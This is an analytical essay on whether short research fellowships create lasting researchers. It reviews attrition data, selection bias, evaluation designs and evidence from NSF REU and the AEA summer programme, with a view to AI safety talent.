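# Do short research fellowships produce lasting researchers, and what does this imply for AI safety talent?

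## What counts as a lasting researcher, and how a programme's effect is measured

A short research fellowship is a programme of weeks to months in which a newcomer does research under the guidance of an experienced researcher, or mentor, usually with a stipend. American universities run such programmes for undergraduates in the summer. In the 2020s several organisations have run them for people who want to work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The organisers generally hope that some fellows will become researchers and stay in research. Finding out whether fellows do so requires different data from finding out whether the fellowship contributed to it.

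The research fellowship takes its method from the laboratory apprenticeship. *Undergraduate Research Experiences for STEM Students* (2017), a review for the US National Academies, describes an apprenticeship as one student, or a few, working with established scientists on a research problem, typically outside class. It traces the practice back more than 200 years to Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian reformer who wanted universities to unite teaching and research. An apprentice may stay in the same laboratory for a term or for several years, whereas a fellowship has a fixed end date and, in most cases, a formal application. A doctorate lasts years, gives the student time to specialise and ends in a recognised qualification. A fellow leaves after a summer or so with one project, no degree and perhaps no next post.

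### Entering, staying and producing

Someone enters research by starting a doctorate, taking a research job or publishing a first paper. Persistence means still doing research, or still working in the field, a stated number of years after the programme. Productivity is how much a researcher produces and how much others use it, which evaluators usually measure by counting papers and citations. A programme can do well on one of these outcomes and poorly on another. For example, nearly all of a summer school's students might start doctorates, but half of them might quit before finishing.

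Whether someone counts as a lasting researcher also depends on how a study defines leaving. *Mapping the gender attrition gap in academic psychology* (2025) treats researchers as having left after five years without a publication. *Survivors in science* (2025), which covers people who first published in 2000, requires at least ten publications, including one between 2020 and 2023. Someone with four papers, the last in 2022, would still count as a researcher under the five-year rule but not under the stricter one.

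Productivity figures can also mislead, because they usually cover only the people who stayed. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) follows scientists who published at ICML and NeurIPS, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Those who stopped appearing there after 2013 were mostly junior, with low output and little impact. When such people leave, the average output of those still counted rises even if nobody has improved. A fellowship that reports citations per alumnus still in research has the same problem.

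### The ordinary rate of leaving science

Many people who begin a scientific career do not stay long, with or without a fellowship. *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, 2018) measured how quickly scientists leave their field, using data on 71,164 astronomers, 20,704 ecologists and 17,646 roboticists (Georgia Tech, *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists” on Research Teams*, 2018). Scientists entered the data when they first published in one of their field's principal journals. The time for half of an entering cohort to leave fell from 35 years in the 1960s to 5 years in the 2010s. Over the same period, the share of scientists who spent their whole career as supporting authors, never leading a paper, rose from 25 to 60 per cent.

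The five-year half-life is probably too short to use as a general yardstick, because an ecologist who moves to a journal outside the principal list looks like someone who has left. Sidelmann and Grimstrup (2025), in *Competition and survival in modern academia*, object that the list also ignores the growing number of journals. Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh (2019), in *Reply to Hanlon*, repeated one of their main analyses using all biology journals. The half-life still fell, but it stayed above five years, going from over 30 years for people who entered in 1981 to about 10 years for those who entered in 2001.

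Hanlon objected to the use of the word "scientist", because people who leave research for other scientific work are still scientists. Milojević and colleagues, who counted people by their contribution to the published record, agreed that counting by degree or occupation also has its uses. They cite American estimates of about 6 million people in science and engineering occupations, but about 23 million with at least one degree in those subjects. A former fellow who advises a government on AI and publishes nothing would count as a loss under the publishing definition but as a success in an alumni survey of who is "working in the field".

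A broader measure of attrition comes from Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying attrition in science*, who used Scopus, a database of publications, to follow scientists in 38 OECD countries and 16 disciplines. They included only people with at least two papers, and counted someone as leaving in the year after the last one. They published separate counts for women and men. Adding these together gives the following shares still publishing:

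| Years since first publication | Started in 2000 (142,776 people) | Started in 2010 (232,843 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 70% | 64% |
| 9 | 55% | 42% |
| 10 | 52% | not available |
| 15 | 41% | not available |
| 19 | 32% | not available |

On these counts, half of the 2000 starters had left by year 11 and half of the 2010 starters by year 8. Among the 2000 starters the losses were steepest in the first four years, so a fellowship that surveys its alumni after a year or two will miss some of them. By this standard, having 80 per cent of alumni in research after two years is not unusual. The comparison is rough because Kwiek and Szymula count from the first paper and leave out everyone who wrote only one, whereas many fellows have yet to publish anything. Fellows who haven't published would presumably drop out faster than the table suggests.

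The averages also hide variation by sex, field, country and period. Among biologists who started in 2000, 58 per cent of women and 49 per cent of men had stopped publishing after ten years; in physics and astronomy the figures were 48 and 47 per cent. Among women in medicine in the same cohort, 42 per cent in Germany and 72 per cent in Portugal were still publishing after ten years. Sidelmann and Grimstrup, who studied 30,149 theoretical physicists, found that nearly all those who started before the 1980s were still active more than a decade later, compared with half or fewer by the 2010s. They attribute the decline to competition for a limited number of permanent posts. If they are right, the number of posts limits what any training programme can do for its alumni.

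It is less clear whether anyone can tell early on who will last. Milojević and colleagues found a statistical link between early output and survival, but early papers, citations and collaboration did not reliably predict which individuals would stay. In theoretical physics, Sidelmann and Grimstrup found that early output and collaboration became reliable predictors as competition grew. Both teams had several years of publications to work with, much more than people who select fellows usually have.

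### Selection and the programme effect

The programme effect is the difference between what fellows went on to do and what they would have done without the programme. Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people, and 80 of them are in the field two years later. Of 100 equally strong applicants who did not get a place, 75 are also in the field. The programme effect is then 80 − 75, or 5 percentage points. The fellows' other 75 successes reflect the selection effect, the part of alumni success that comes from who was admitted or chose to attend.

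The two ways of counting give very different costs per researcher. If each of the 100 places costs $10,000, the programme spends $1 million. That is $12,500 for each of the 80 alumni in the field, but $200,000 for each of the 5 added researchers, meaning people who would not have been in the field without the programme. The second figure is sixteen times the first. This ratio is the fellows' rate divided by the gap between their rate and that of the unplaced applicants, so when the gap is small, a slight change in it changes the ratio a lot. With the same 80 alumni in the field, the ratio would be 40 if 78 of the unplaced applicants had reached the field, and 4 if only 60 had.

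This way of counting leaves out some of a programme's effect, because a fellow who would have reached the field anyway, but who arrives a year sooner or better trained, adds nothing to the 5.

The National Academies committee describes three ways selection affects the figures. Students who seek out research may already be more motivated or better prepared. Staff and mentors pick the applicants they think most likely to succeed. People who are struggling or unhappy drop out of the programme or stop answering surveys. A fellowship that gets better at choosing applicants will report better alumni careers even if it teaches its fellows nothing.

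Small groups also make it hard to distinguish a real effect from chance. With 100 people in each group, an estimated effect of 5 percentage points would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −7 to 17 points. An evaluator would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A programme with a few dozen places a year would take decades to reach that number.

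### Kinds of comparison, from weakest to strongest

Nobody can observe the same people both with and without a fellowship, so evaluators compare fellows with similar people who did not take part. The quality of the estimate depends largely on how similar the two groups are.

A survey of former fellows alone has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the programme's effect from the selection effect. It may also misstate how many alumni stayed in the field, because not everyone replies. If 60 of 100 alumni reply and 51 of those are in the field, the organiser can report 85 per cent. The true figure could be anywhere from 51 per cent, if none of the other 40 stayed, to 91 per cent, if all of them did. People who have left have less reason to reply, so the true figure is probably below 85 per cent. The National Academies committee also warns that answers about plans and interest shift with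 recent events, such as a failed experiment, and with what respondents think the questioner wants to hear. It advises asking participants at the start for permission to link their administrative records, which reduces the dependence on replies.

Asking people before and after the programme does not solve the problem. *Program Applicants as a Comparison Group in Evaluating Training Programs* (Bell, Orr and colleagues, 1995) describes the same difficulty in evaluations of American job training. People tended to enroll at a low point, often just after losing a job, and their earnings would have partly recovered without any training. Evaluators who compared earnings before and after the training credited it with that recovery. Something similar could happen with fellowships, since people tend to apply when they are already turning towards research.

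**Matching** compares participants with non-participants who have similar recorded traits, such as grades and prior research. A common version uses those traits to estimate each person's probability of taking part, then compares people with similar probabilities. Matching works only if the recorded traits capture everything that affects both taking part and later success. The National Academies committee reports that Rodenbusch and colleagues used 13 traits to study a research programme for first-year students at the University of Texas at Austin. The traits included test scores, parents' income and science credits from school, but no measure of how much a student wanted to be a scientist. The committee raises the same doubt about most studies of undergraduate research.

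In the 1970s and early 1980s, evaluators of a large federal job training programme compared trainees with similar workers in the general population and reached considerably different conclusions depending on their statistical method. Bell and colleagues note that the estimates differed markedly even when the samples and data were identical.

**Applicants who did not attend.** Bell and colleagues proposed drawing the comparison group from applicants who withdrew, failed the screening, or won a place but never turned up. All of them wanted to take part when they applied, which solves much of the motivation problem that matching leaves open. But they still differ from participants. Staff rejected some because they looked weaker, and others withdrew because they had lost interest. Including either group makes the programme seem better than it is, while including those who withdrew for a better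 offer makes it seem worse. A rejection may also put someone off the field. Bell and colleagues suggest recording the criteria that staff used so that evaluators can adjust for them. A fellowship could easily do this by keeping its reviewers' scores.

**Cutoff comparisons.** Evaluators can also use those scores to compare applicants just above an admission or funding line with those just below it. If a fellowship admits everyone who scores 70 or more, applicants with 69 and 71 are very similar except that only one got a place. A sudden jump at the line in the share who later work in research is good evidence of a programme effect. The method is unreliable if staff move favoured applicants over the line. It also needs many applicants close to the line, and the result applies to borderline candidates, who may gain more or less from a place than the strongest ones.

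**Randomised trials.** In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which eligible applicants get a place, so the two groups differ only by chance at the start. This requires more eligible applicants than places. The National Academies committee mentions a research course where one attempt failed because too few students signed up, though enough did the next year. In another rare case, Hathaway and colleagues compared applicants for research positions that were assigned at random. According to the committee, 82 per cent of those with a position went on to graduate school, against 65 per cent of those without. The multiplier is a little under 5 rather than 16, although entry into graduate school does not show who stayed in research.

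Even when a lottery decides who gets a fellowship, what happens afterwards can lower the measured effect. Applicants who lost have little reason to answer a survey from the programme that turned them down, and if those who reply are mostly the ones who reached the field, the effect will look too small. Losers can also join another programme. Suppose 80 in 100 people reach the field after a fellowship and 70 in 100 without one, and half of those who lose the lottery get into an equally good programme elsewhere. Then 75 in 100 losers reach the field, and the trial shows an effect of 5 points, although a fellowship adds 10 points compared with none. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a funder if the other programme had spare places. If it was full, each loser who got in took a place from somebody else, and the funder would also need to know what happened to that person.

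## Undergraduate research summers in American laboratories

Since 1987 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research, has paid for students to spend a summer in a laboratory through its Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU) programme. Placements typically last about ten weeks. Each student receives a stipend and works on a research project under a faculty member, usually alongside other REU students at the same host institution, or site. According to *Research Experiences for Undergraduates*, the research firm Mathematica's description of its evaluation work for the NSF, the programme aims to attract students, especially women, minorities, people with disabilities and veterans, to careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and to keep them there.

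American undergraduates also do a great deal of research outside REU. About half of the natural and social science graduates surveyed in 2003 and 2004 had done research as students, and about 1 in 15 had done research sponsored by a federal science agency. Students who miss out on REU can therefore often find research elsewhere. The National Academies committee found that nobody has systematically collected figures on how many undergraduate research programmes exist or who takes part.

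### Surveys of participants

SRI International, a research institute in California, surveyed almost 15,000 people about undergraduate research between 2003 and 2005. About 4,500 were students who had taken part in NSF-funded programmes, and some 3,300 of these answered again two years later. In the second round, 68 per cent said the research had increased their interest in a STEM career, 24 per cent reported no change and 8 per cent had become less interested. A summer that shows someone early that research does not suit them may be useful to that person, although it lowers the persistence rate. Also in the second round, 29 per cent said they now expected to take a doctorate but had not expected to before college.

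The last figure has no comparison group, but SRI's separate survey of 3,400 people aged 22 to 35 with STEM degrees does. In that survey, 19 per cent of people who had done federally sponsored research had newly come to expect a doctorate, compared with 12 per cent of those who had done other research and 5 per cent of those who had done none. Selection probably explains part of the gap of 7 to 14 points between those who did research and those who did not. Fourteen per cent of those who did research said they had wanted a doctorate before starting college, against 7 per cent of those who did not. Among the NSF students, 88 per cent traced their interest in STEM to childhood or high school.

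All of these answers are self-reported, and some respondents in their thirties were recalling what they had expected at 18. Students also seem to overstate their plans when they answer on a rating scale. The National Academies committee cites Weston and Laursen, who compared such ratings with students' comments in their own words and found that the ratings exaggerated how much more likely students had become to go to graduate school. Participants sometimes report smaller effects in interviews. At one eight-week REU site that took ten undergraduates and five schoolteachers, participants described gains in confidence, but most did not report a strong influence on their decisions about graduate school or research careers.

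### Students matched on their records

Eagan, Hurtado and colleagues (2013), in *Making a Difference in Science Education*, followed a national sample of 4,152 students at 219 colleges, all of whom had planned to study a STEM subject when they arrived in 2004. In 2008 the students reported whether they had joined an undergraduate research programme and whether they intended to go to graduate or professional school. Eagan and colleagues tried to adjust for who takes part by matching participants with non-participants on their background and their plans at entry.

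Participation was associated with a 14 to 17 percentage point increase in the probability of planning graduate study in STEM. The estimated effect was about the same for participants and non-participants, so if the effect is real, non-participants would gain about as much from a place as participants. Participation made no difference to plans for graduate study in other subjects.

When Eagan and colleagues also adjusted for students' experiences during college, such as grades, contact with teaching assistants and support from faculty, the estimate fell to 9 points. It is hard to say which figure is more accurate. If research programmes work mainly by giving students a mentor, adjusting for mentoring removes part of the effect, and 9 is too low. But the earlier estimate is too high if professors invite students they already know and support into their laboratories. The survey can't distinguish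 these possibilities because students reported their research, mentoring and plans at the same time. Some students may also have decided on graduate school first and then sought research experience to strengthen their applications.

The outcome also falls short of a research career. Eagan and colleagues count the health professions as STEM, so a student who plans to become a doctor and never do research again counts as a success. Many people also do not carry out their plans. Eagan and colleagues cite a study by Nevill and Chen in which about half of graduates who planned further study had enrolled within ten years, compared with about 17 per cent of those with no such plans. At those rates, 100 more people with plans would mean about 33 more enrolments, so a rise of 9 to 17 points in plans would raise enrolment by only 3 to 6 points. This conversion is rough because Nevill and Chen's figures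 cover all subjects and plans formed in a laboratory may be firmer than most.

University records avoid the problem of stated intentions. Barker, Messier and colleagues (2023), in *Undergraduate Research Experience and Post-graduate Achievement Among Students from Underrepresented Groups*, used them to study 10,143 students at the 23 campuses of California State University. All had joined an NSF-supported scheme for students from groups that are scarce in STEM, which offers advice, academic help and other support. Some also did research with a faculty mentor, during term or in the summer, and others did not. Because everyone belonged to the scheme, its other services should not account for much of the difference between the two groups. Barker and colleagues matched the students on race, sex, age, subject, family income, earlier academic record and features of their campus, and estimated the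 following rates:

| Outcome | Entered as first-years: no research | Entered as first-years: research | Transferred in: no research | Transferred in: research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM bachelor's degree | 54% | 86% | 72% | 90% |
| Any enrolment after the bachelor's degree | 35% | 54% | 42% | 57% |
| STEM master's degree or doctorate | 6% | 15% | 9% | 17% |

These differences are large, but part of them probably comes from timing. The SRI surveys found that undergraduates who do research are mainly in their third and fourth years. Students who drop out in their first year have had little chance to do any, so they usually end up in the group without research. This would produce a gap in bachelor's degrees even if research had no effect, and the gap would carry over to graduate degrees.

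A simple estimate of this distortion assumes that everyone with a STEM graduate degree first earned a STEM bachelor's degree. On that assumption, among first-year entrants who finished the bachelor's degree, 17 per cent of those with research experience (15 in 86) then earned a graduate degree, compared with 11 per cent of those without it (6 in 54). The gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to 6. But if research experience helped some students finish college, this calculation removes a real benefit along with the distortion.

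Barker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure research caused the differences, because it was not assigned at random. They followed students for longer than most studies do, through to completed graduate degrees. But they combined master's degrees with doctorates, and students who joined the scheme near the end of the 2004 to 2019 period had little time to finish either.

Neither of these studies could match students on how much they wanted to be scientists when they took up research. According to the National Academies committee, Schultz and colleagues came closer. They followed students from underrepresented groups, comparing those in a research programme funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, with others outside it who had started with a similar interest in biomedical careers. Students in the programme kept their interest but did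 not become more interested, while the comparison students lost some of theirs. A survey of only the participants before and after the programme would have shown no change, and an evaluator might have concluded that the programme did nothing. One weakness the committee notes is that Schultz and colleagues did not report whether the comparison students had the same opportunities to do research.

### REU students and unsuccessful applicants

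In a 2018 study, Alan Wilson of Auburn University and colleagues tried to account for differences in motivation by looking only at people who had applied to REU. They compared 88 participants from five REU sites with demographically similar applicants who did not get a place. The participants were more likely to go on to a doctoral programme and had significantly more presentations, publications and awards.

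Auburn University, in *Study: Undergrad research experiences benefit students, society*, announced that REU students were "48 percent more likely" to pursue a doctorate in a STEM subject. This figure is relative, so the gap in percentage points depends on how many of the other applicants pursued one. If 20 per cent of them did, the rate for REU students would be about 30 per cent, a gap of 10 points. If 40 per cent did, it would be about 59 per cent, a gap of 19 points.

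On the most favourable assumption, that REU caused the whole difference, the ratio implies that 0.48 ÷ 1.48, or about 32 per cent, of the participants who started doctorates would not have done so without it. The cost per added doctoral student would then be about three times the cost per participant who started a doctorate.

With so few people, the true difference could be much larger or smaller. If both groups had 88 members and the rates were 30 and 20 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 22 percentage points. With rates of 59 and 40 per cent, it would run from about 5 to 34.

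Selection remains a problem even though everyone applied. REU reviewers typically read letters of recommendation and personal statements, and may know something about the applicant's teachers. Two third-year biology students of the same sex and ethnicity look identical in a demographic match, even if one has a letter describing how she found the fault in a failed experiment and the other has a letter saying only that she got a good grade. If reviewers can recognise such promise, the students they admit would do better than the others even without the summer programme.

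Selection of this kind could in principle account for the whole result. Suppose REU has no effect, and half of applicants with strong letters eventually start a doctorate, compared with a quarter of the rest. If 85 per cent of admitted students and 25 per cent of the comparison applicants had strong letters, about 46 per cent of the admitted students would start doctorates, against 31 per cent of the others. That is a ratio of 1.48, the same as in the study. Reviewers would have to sort applicants very well to produce such a difference, so selection probably explains only some of the result. But some unsuccessful applicants presumably did research elsewhere, which would make the measured effect too small.

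The figures on presentations and publications are harder to interpret than those on doctorates. A summer project can itself lead to a poster or a paper, so a student who presents the results and then leaves science still raises the count. Wilson and colleagues believe that REU works through its funding, its access to equipment and field sites, and the company of other student researchers, but comparing participants with applicants cannot show which of these mattered.

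### Longer programmes

A ten-week summer is short compared with some other undergraduate programmes. The Meyerhoff Scholars Program at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, supports minority students in STEM throughout college and requires them all to do research on campus during the academic year, though the amount varies widely. Some scholars only take part in an annual research symposium, others take research courses for credit, and others join MARC U-STAR, a federal training scheme for future biomedical researchers.

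Carter, Mandell and Maton (2009) compared Meyerhoff scholars with different amounts of research experience across 13 entering classes. The National Academies committee reports that those who joined MARC U-STAR or took research courses over several semesters were significantly more likely to enter a STEM doctoral programme than those who did less research. All of them had passed the same selection and received the same general support, which makes this a better comparison than one with ordinary students. But MARC U-STAR is meant for students who already intend to take a doctorate, so one would expect them to enrol more often even if the extra research had no effect. The committee also warns that Meyerhoff students are highly selected, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The study did not follow students beyond entry to the doctorate.

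The Freshman Research Initiative at the University of Texas at Austin reaches students much earlier, offering up to three research courses in sequence from the first year, with more independence at each stage. Rodenbusch and colleagues (2016) found that students who completed all three were more likely to graduate within six years and to graduate with a STEM degree, though the matching method did not account for students' desire to become scientists. SSTI, an American non-profit concerned with science and economic development, puts the increase in STEM retention at almost 25 per cent. *Freshman Research Immersion*, a set of university slides, reports a 17 per cent increase in the graduation rate. Students from underrepresented groups did as well as the others.

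Completing three courses takes a student into the second year, so anyone who left college before then could not be in the group that completed them. Unless the comparison students had also stayed that long, some of the gain reflects this head start. Rodenbusch also directed the initiative, according to UT Austin's *Hands-On Science Courses Boost Graduation Rates and STEM Retention*, so a replication by someone else would be useful. Still, the study's claims were more modest than the programme's publicity. UT Austin advertises that students in the initiative graduate with higher grades and are three times more likely to pursue an advanced degree. The matched study found no difference in grades, and its main results concern the bachelor's degree rather than anything after it.

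### Random assignment and the National Academies' verdict

The University of Michigan might be expected to provide the best evidence on undergraduate research, because applicants outnumbered places and staff chose some of them at random. Nagda and colleagues (1998) found that those who got a place were less likely to drop out. According to the National Academies committee, the difference was largest among African American students and statistically significant only for them. White participants dropped out at half the rate of white students in the control group, but chance could explain that gap. Hispanic participants were only slightly less likely to drop out than Hispanic students without a place.

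The later Michigan study, by Hathaway and colleagues, is weaker evidence than the committee's account suggests. The committee describes the students who did no research, 65 per cent of whom went on to graduate school, as applicants who lost a random draw. Eagan and colleagues describe it as a comparison of three groups of alumni. They report that 81.5 per cent of those in the university's research programme went on to graduate education, compared with 82 per cent of those who had found research elsewhere on campus and 65.4 per cent of those who had done none.

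If that is right, the comparison was no longer random. Some students who lost the draw found research elsewhere, and they were probably the more determined ones, so removing them leaves a weaker group to compare with the programme's alumni. If half of the applicants who lost the draw had found research elsewhere, the whole losing group would have gone to graduate school at a rate of about 74 per cent, and the advantage of winning a place would be 8 points instead of 16. Doing research could still have a larger effect than that, because half of the losing group would have done it too.

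In a 2017 review commissioned by the NSF, a National Academies committee concluded that most studies of undergraduate research either describe a single programme or report correlations, and that only a few can support causal claims. Most of those few find that research experience makes students more likely to stay in STEM. From the evidence as a whole, the committee judged that taking part benefits students, while acknowledging that this evidence consists mainly of short-term gains reported by students who had chosen to take part. It also found little research on how these programmes work or which of their features matter most, and recommended that funders pay for some programmes designed from the start to answer such questions.

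That seems a fair reading, and later studies by Wilson and Barker support it, though they don't establish causation. But in most of this literature, "staying in STEM" means finishing a science degree or entering graduate school, and many people who do either never become researchers. None of these studies shows how many participants were still doing research ten or fifteen years later.

In 2010 Congress passed a law requiring that REU participants' employment and studies be tracked until they graduate and for at least three years afterwards. Mathematica worked on a pilot tracking system between 2015 and 2020. Three years is enough to see who starts a doctorate, but a student who begins one straight after college would normally still be working on it when the required tracking ends.

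## The American Economic Association's summer programme

Since 1974 the American Economic Association (AEA), the main professional body for US economists, has run a summer programme to prepare undergraduates, mainly from minority groups, for an economics doctorate. Evaluators have followed its applicants long enough to see who finished a doctorate and who got an academic job, whereas the studies of REU did not track these outcomes.

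The programme grew out of talks that the AEA began in 1969 with a group of black economists. *The Causal Effects of Participation in the American Economic Association Summer Minority Program* cites Price (2005) for the finding that no black American received a doctorate in economics that year. Each host university runs the programme for a few years before another takes over. By 2012 eleven hosts had taught about 960 students, or some 25 a year. Sessions typically last seven or eight weeks but have ranged from five to nine. The programme generally covers travel and living costs and pays a modest stipend, because most students need to earn money over the summer and many could take a paid internship instead.

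### Coursework, research and advice

In its early years the programme was more of a preparatory course than a research fellowship. *Can a Summer Make a Difference?* (Becker, Rouse and Chen, 2014) describes a first curriculum of advanced undergraduate economics and an introduction to mathematical economics. Later hosts added research and econometrics, the statistical methods economists use, usually cutting macroeconomics to make room. In 2001 the University of Colorado Denver split the teaching into foundation and advanced levels, and replaced advanced macroeconomics with research methods and data analysis. Students who finished the foundation level could return for a second summer.

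By 2025 every student did a research project. The American Economic Association's *Report of the Committee on the Status of Minority Groups* (2026) lists topics such as racial disparities in mortgage approvals and the effect of evictions on household earnings. In the summer of 2025, 131 people completed an application and 40 attended. All 40 also took courses in mathematics, microeconomics, econometrics and research methods.

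Students also get help after the summer. Cook (2024), in *Lessons from the American Economic Association Summer Program*, recalls that students at Michigan State University, where she directed the programme, finished the first summer well trained but unsure what to do next. Her team added a compulsory advising session in which each student planned the next two or three years. More recently, Howard University placed students in groups of four with an established economist, and they can stay in these groups for up to three years. The AEA also encourages those who start a doctorate to join a separate mentoring scheme. Antman, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Mentoring Underrepresented Minority Groups in Economics*, found that members of this scheme were more likely to hold tenured or tenure-track posts. Any long-run effect of the summer therefore includes some of the effect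 of later support.

### The survey of applicants

Between October 2010 and March 2011, Becker and colleagues sent a web survey to 1,464 people who had applied to the programme, and offered $25 for a reply. They received 473 usable replies, a response rate of 32 per cent. Of these, 329 came from people who had attended and 144 from applicants who had not.

The comparison group comes from only three hosts, Stanford, Denver and Duke, because the others had not kept good enough applicant records. Most of its members had been turned down by the programme. Nineteen per cent of all respondents, or about 90 people, said they had not got a place. Another 6 per cent, or about 28, had declined one or could not attend for reasons such as poor health. The other 26 or so members of the comparison group fit neither description.

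Becker and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, race, ethnicity, the number of colleges attended, whether a parent had a graduate degree, and whether the student had graduated from an elite research university or a historically black college. They had no data on students' grades, even though Price reports that directors usually chose students mainly on their grades.

They based their main estimates only on people who had applied to Stanford or Denver by 2002, so that everyone had at least eight years to make progress. The table compares these estimates with those for all respondents, showing adjusted effects in percentage points.

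| Outcome | Rate among those who did not attend (applied by 2002) | Estimated effect (applied by 2002) | Estimated effect (all respondents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied to a doctoral programme in economics | 16% | +46 | +43 |
| Started one | 11% | +45 | +40 |
| Completed one | 9% | +26 | +17 |
| Ever held an economics-related academic job | 9% | +15 | +10 |
| Held one at the time of the survey | 5% | +16 | +10 |

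The journal version, *Can a summer make a difference?* (2016), gives the same headline results.

The effect shrinks from 45 percentage points on starting a doctorate to 26 on completing one because many people who start do not finish. Becker and colleagues cite research showing that about 60 per cent of economics doctoral students finish. At that rate, 45 extra entrants would produce 27 extra doctorates, close to the estimated 26. The programme therefore seems to have worked by getting more people to start. Among those who started, participants were slightly less likely to finish than the comparison group, though the difference could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues suggest that the programme encouraged some weaker students to apply.

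The fall from 26 points to 15 has a different cause. Many economists with doctorates work in government, central banks or business, but Becker and colleagues count only teaching and professorial posts as academic jobs, so a researcher at the Federal Reserve would not qualify. When they counted economics-related jobs at any educational or research institution, the effect was 30 points. This is larger than the effect on doctorates, presumably because some of these jobs do not require a doctorate. The estimates also cover different people. About 160 respondents in the main group answered the job questions, but the estimate for completed doctorates covers only 90.

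### Added doctorates and their cost

Becker and colleagues used the 26-point estimate to calculate the programme's effect on the profession. About 500 students attended between 1993 and 2012. If 26 per cent of them earned a doctorate that they would not otherwise have earned, the programme added 500 × 0.26 = 130 doctorates. Over the same period, American universities awarded either 628 or 777 economics doctorates to minority students, depending on the data source. The programme would then account for 21 or 17 per cent of those doctorates.

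This is an estimate of the doctorates the programme added, not the share of doctorates that went to its alumni. Augsburg University's *American Economic Association Summer Program and Minority Scholarship Program* confuses the two when it says that as many as 20 per cent of these doctorates went to graduates of the programme. The alumni share should be larger, because it includes people who would have earned a doctorate anyway.

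The calculation assumes that an effect measured at two hosts held for every summer in the period, and that alumni did not take doctoral places from other minority students. With the 17-point estimate for all respondents, the programme would have added 85 doctorates, or 11 to 14 per cent of the total.

The programme's budget per participant was $22,178 in 2003 and $25,889 in 2006, both in 2013 dollars. At 0.26 added doctorates per participant, each added doctorate cost about $85,000 to $100,000. Becker and colleagues estimate about $92,500 by dividing roughly $12 million of spending over twenty years by 130 doctorates. Neither estimate includes the cost of the doctorate itself or what students could have earned over the summer.

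They compare this with two other ways of producing minority economists. Paying for talented students to attend an elite university instead of a less selective one would cost about $520,000 per doctorate, and paying for a master's degree first would cost nearly $300,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the summer programme, because the two larger figures count every doctorate, including those that students would have earned without help. At $24,000 per participant, the programme would cost less per doctorate than the master's route if its true effect was more than about 8 percentage points.

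The 26-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 44 points. Each added doctorate would cost $340,000 at the low end of that interval and $55,000 at the high end. The interval reflects only chance, not bias in who replied or who got a place.

### Who answered the survey

About 38 per cent of alumni replied, judging by the number of students at each host, compared with about 24 per cent of the applicants who had not attended. Becker and colleagues checked whether the relationship between replying and sex or current AEA membership differed between the two groups, and found no significant difference. But this check would miss a tendency for economists in both groups to reply more often than everyone else.

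The programme's own follow-up gives reason to suspect such a tendency. In the survey, about 35 per cent of participants in the main group had completed an economics doctorate, but Price reports that only 46 of 720 alumni had done so by 2001, with about 60 more still enrolled. Even if all 60 finished, the share would be about 15 per cent.

Many of the 720 had attended recently, but the older groups are also far below 35 per cent. About 450 students attended between 1974 and 1990, and 41 of them, or 9 per cent, had an economics doctorate by June 2002. Stanford, which taught most of the students eligible for the main estimate, had 123 participants between 1991 and 1995, five of whom had a doctorate by June 2002. To reach 35 per cent by the time of the survey, 38 more would have had to finish in under nine years. The discrepancy is large, though the programme may have lost track of some alumni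 and later groups may have done better.

Uneven response rates could explain it. If people with economics doctorates were four times as likely as others to answer the relevant question, true completion rates of 12 per cent for participants and 2.4 per cent for the comparison group would appear in the survey as 35 and 9 per cent. The real difference would be just under 10 points instead of 26, and each added doctorate would cost about $230,000 to $270,000. The factor of four is only an illustration, but a 12 per cent completion rate fits the programme's follow-up much better than 35 per cent. An effect of around 10 points therefore seems more plausible than 26, even before allowing for selection.

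### Differences between those who attended and those who did not

Becker and colleagues describe their estimates as probable upper bounds, because participants may have differed from the comparison group in ways the study could not measure. The most obvious possible difference is in grades, but participants may also have studied more mathematics or had stronger references or firmer plans. According to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, a magazine about American universities, some students who join the programme may already have been offered a place on a master's or doctoral course.

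Parental education, one of the measured traits, can be used to estimate how large a hidden difference would have to be to explain the results. In the main group, applicants with a parent who held a graduate degree were 30 percentage points more likely to complete an economics doctorate, other things being equal. Forty-six per cent of participants had such a parent, compared with 38 per cent of the comparison group. That 8-point gap accounts for only about 2 points of difference in doctorates (0.08 × 30). A hidden trait with the same influence would have to be 87 points more common among participants to produce the full 26-point difference, but only 33 points more common to produce a 10-point difference. A 33-point gap in the share with good grades is quite possible if directors selected on grades.

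Selection on grades is therefore unlikely to explain an effect as large as 26 points, but it could explain much or all of an effect of 10. Becker and colleagues also tried matching and another statistical model, and got estimates of 25 and 31 points. Neither method addresses this problem, because both rely on the same recorded traits.

Price studied a different question, whether black economists who had attended the programme had more successful academic careers than black economists who had not, and tried to account for hidden differences between the two groups. One of Price's two methods, like matching, used only recorded traits. The other, a Heckman correction, models attendance and career success together and tries to remove the influence of unrecorded traits that affect both. It depends on strong assumptions about how those traits are distributed.

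The results varied with the method and sample, but overall suggested that attending improved four career outcomes. When Price compared only people with similar probabilities of attending, the evidence pointed to benefits for research productivity and access to research funding. Everyone in the study already had a doctorate, so it cannot show whether the programme leads more people to earn one. It suggests that alumni who become economists are at least as productive as their peers, which one might not expect if the programme mainly drew weaker students into the profession.

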